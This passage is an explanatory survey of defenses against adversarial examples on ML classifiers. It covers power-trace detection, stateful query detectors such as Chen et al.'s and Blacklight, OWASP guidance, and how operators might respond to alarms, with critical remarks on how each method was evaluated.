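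The detector needs only clean inputs for calibration. For each class, the operator records about 100 power traces, picks one at random as a template, and measures how strongly the others correlate with it. When a new input arrives, the detector compares its trace with the template for the class that the model predicts. It flags the input if the correlation is unusually low for a clean input, with a p-value below 10⁻⁵. Like kernel density, this is a reference-set method, but it uses power traces instead of features.

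In 318,400 tests with images and spoken commands on two microcontrollers, the detector missed 40 attacks and raised no false alarms. The tests included both clean and attacked inputs, but Paul and Zuzak don't say how many were clean. Even 30,000 clean inputs without a false alarm would be consistent with a true rate of 0.01%, or 100 false alarms a day in the service described above.

The threshold also depends on an assumption about rare events. A hundred clean traces can't show what happens once in 100,000 inputs, so Paul and Zuzak assume that the correlations follow a bell curve. They checked this with a standard statistical test, but a test on 100 values reveals little about the far end of the curve. (The formula they print is puzzling too. With 100 clean correlations, it tests whether the new value equals their average, and at this threshold it would flag well over half of all clean inputs.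 The experiments presumably used a different calculation.)

Running the check on the microcontroller itself increases the time per input from about 1 millisecond to 2.6. Paul and Zuzak estimate that sending the trace to a second chip takes longer, from 13 milliseconds with a fast connection to 871 with a slow one. The device can hold back the model's answer until the check is complete, or release it at once and raise any alarm afterwards. The second option avoids the delay but may let the device act on an attacked input before the alarm.

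Ageing, hardware faults and model updates also change power consumption, and the detector can't distinguish them from an attack. Paul and Zuzak recommend repeating the calibration periodically.

Their adaptive test was weak because the attacker never searched for an input whose power trace looks normal for the wrong class. The attacker began with a strong attack and reduced the changes to the input until the detector no longer flagged it. In 500 attempts with each type of attack, the model always classified the resulting input correctly. Someone with a copy of the model could look for images that give its last layer typical values for the wrong class, much as Carlini and Wagner did against kernel density detection.

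### Comparing an input with earlier queries

An attacker without access to the model's internals often has to send it thousands of slightly different versions of the same picture. Each version may look harmless, but the series is conspicuous. A stateful detector stores earlier queries and flags a new one that is too similar to them.

*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) describes a detector that keeps a separate history of queries for each user. A neural network turns each queried picture into a short list of numbers, so that similar-looking pictures get similar lists. The detector computes the average distance from a new query's list to its k nearest neighbours in the history and flags the query if this average is too small. Comparing raw pixels would be easier to evade, because a slight rotation changes many pixel values, and would require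 storing users' pictures.

The detector's threshold was set so that 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 training images would be flagged if they arrived in random order. This false alarm rate is one-fiftieth of the usual 5%, but it may be higher in practice because people upload the same photograph twice, send several shots of one scene, or submit successive frames of a video, which all resemble an attack more than a random sequence of CIFAR-10 images does.

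When the detector flags a query, the operator closes the account and can clear its history. Chen and colleagues therefore measure success by the number of accounts an attacker needs, assuming that each account requires something like a phone number or a valid credit card. *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (2022), which applies the detector to attacks that make a model perform a different task, points out that the detector needs k stored queries before it can check the next one, so it can raise at most one alarm every k + 1 queries. If k is 50, an attacker making 5,100 queries loses at most 100 accounts.

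Chen and colleagues also designed an attack against their own detector, which they call query blinding. The attacker alters each query so that it no longer resembles the earlier ones, then uses the model's outputs to infer what it would have returned for the original queries. They report that their detector withstood this attack.

### Blacklight

*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) replaces the distance calculation with hashing. A hash function turns data into a short code, and normally even a tiny change to the data produces a completely different code. Blacklight therefore computes many hashes from different samples of the picture and keeps a small set of them as the picture's fingerprint. Two nearly identical pictures share most of these hashes. If a fingerprint contains 50 hashes and the threshold is 25, for example, Blacklight flags a new query that shares 40 hashes with an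 earlier one.

The detector looks up the hashes in a table, so the average search time doesn't grow with the number of stored queries. It also compares queries from all users, which matters if an attacker spreads their queries over many accounts.

Li and colleagues tested Blacklight on five types of attack that usually need thousands of queries. It detected most of them after two to six queries. The exception was the Boundary attack, which starts from a picture of the target class and works back towards the original. Blacklight needed just under 40 queries on average to detect it. In the other attacks, Blacklight flagged more than 90% of queries, while the detector of Chen and colleagues flagged fewer than 2%.

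The difference matters if the attacker continues after the first alarm. When the system rejected every flagged query, no attack succeeded against Blacklight, while 78% to 100% succeeded against the earlier detector. But the earlier detector was designed to make attackers pay for new accounts, not to block every flagged query, so this comparison favours Blacklight. Blacklight's developers also ran the tests.

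Blacklight can't store queries forever, so Li and colleagues suggest clearing them every day or two. An attacker could send only one query between resets, but an attack with 10,000 queries would then take more than 27 years.

Neither detector can catch an attack prepared on another model, because the protected model may receive only a single altered picture. Later attacks also make their queries less alike to avoid stateful detectors. An operator can respond by flagging weaker similarities, but this causes more false alarms on queries from honest users. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derives upper limits on the detection rate for a broad class of these detectors. The researchers note that developers usually choose the similarity measure and threshold by hand, based on what works in their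 tests.

### OWASP's advice on single inputs and series

OWASP warns that checking individual inputs for anomalies is often ineffective against adversarial examples, because attackers make them resemble normal inputs. Visible patches, such as a sticker on a traffic sign, may be easier to detect. Whether a detector is worth using depends on its detection rate, the number of false alarms, the delay it causes and the work of installing it. OWASP says that only a representative test can settle this.

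To detect attacks that use a series of inputs, OWASP recommends looking for groups of very similar queries within a period of time. Comparing each query only with the one before is not enough, because an attacker could send unrelated images in between. A steady rise in the model's confidence across similar inputs is another warning sign. Inputs spread evenly across the range of possible inputs may mean someone is trying to copy the model. But researchers and testers also send such series, and attackers can split theirs among several accounts.

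Counting alarms per user can make even a mediocre detector more useful. Suppose an honest user sends 20 pictures a day and the detector wrongly flags each with a probability of 5%. If the alarms were independent, the chance of ten or more in a day would be about one in 90 million, while an attacker who sends thousands of queries could reach ten quickly. But the alarms are not independent. An honest user whose unusual camera repeatedly triggers the detector may well reach ten too, so a high count should lead to a closer look rather than an automatic ban.

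OWASP also recommends limiting how many queries each user can send. At one query a minute, an attack that needs 10,000 queries takes about seven days, which gives the operator time to notice. The limit has no effect on transfer attacks. It is also unsuitable for some systems, such as emergency dispatch, where a delay could be more dangerous than an attack.

### What to do after a flag

OWASP advises operators to decide in advance how to respond to each type of alarm, based on how certain the detection is and how much harm an attack could do. The system can stop immediately, clean the input and continue, or switch to a more cautious mode with human oversight. It can also slow or suspend the account, keep the evidence for an investigation, or only log the event.

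One way to apply this is to use two thresholds. With detector A and a million inputs a day, the system could block every input above the 0.1% threshold, which would stop 58 attacks and 1,000 clean inputs. Another 37 attacks and about 49,000 clean inputs would fall between the 0.1% and 5% thresholds. Blocking these would anger many users, but the system could log them or send them to a slower, more robust model.

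If the system rejects a flagged input at once, the attacker learns what the detector decided and can adjust the next attempt. Chen and colleagues therefore suggest that an operator may wait for a random number of further queries before closing the account, so that the attacker can't tell which query raised the alarm. The delay gives the attacker a few more answers from the model, so it is a poor choice where a single wrong answer could cause serious harm.
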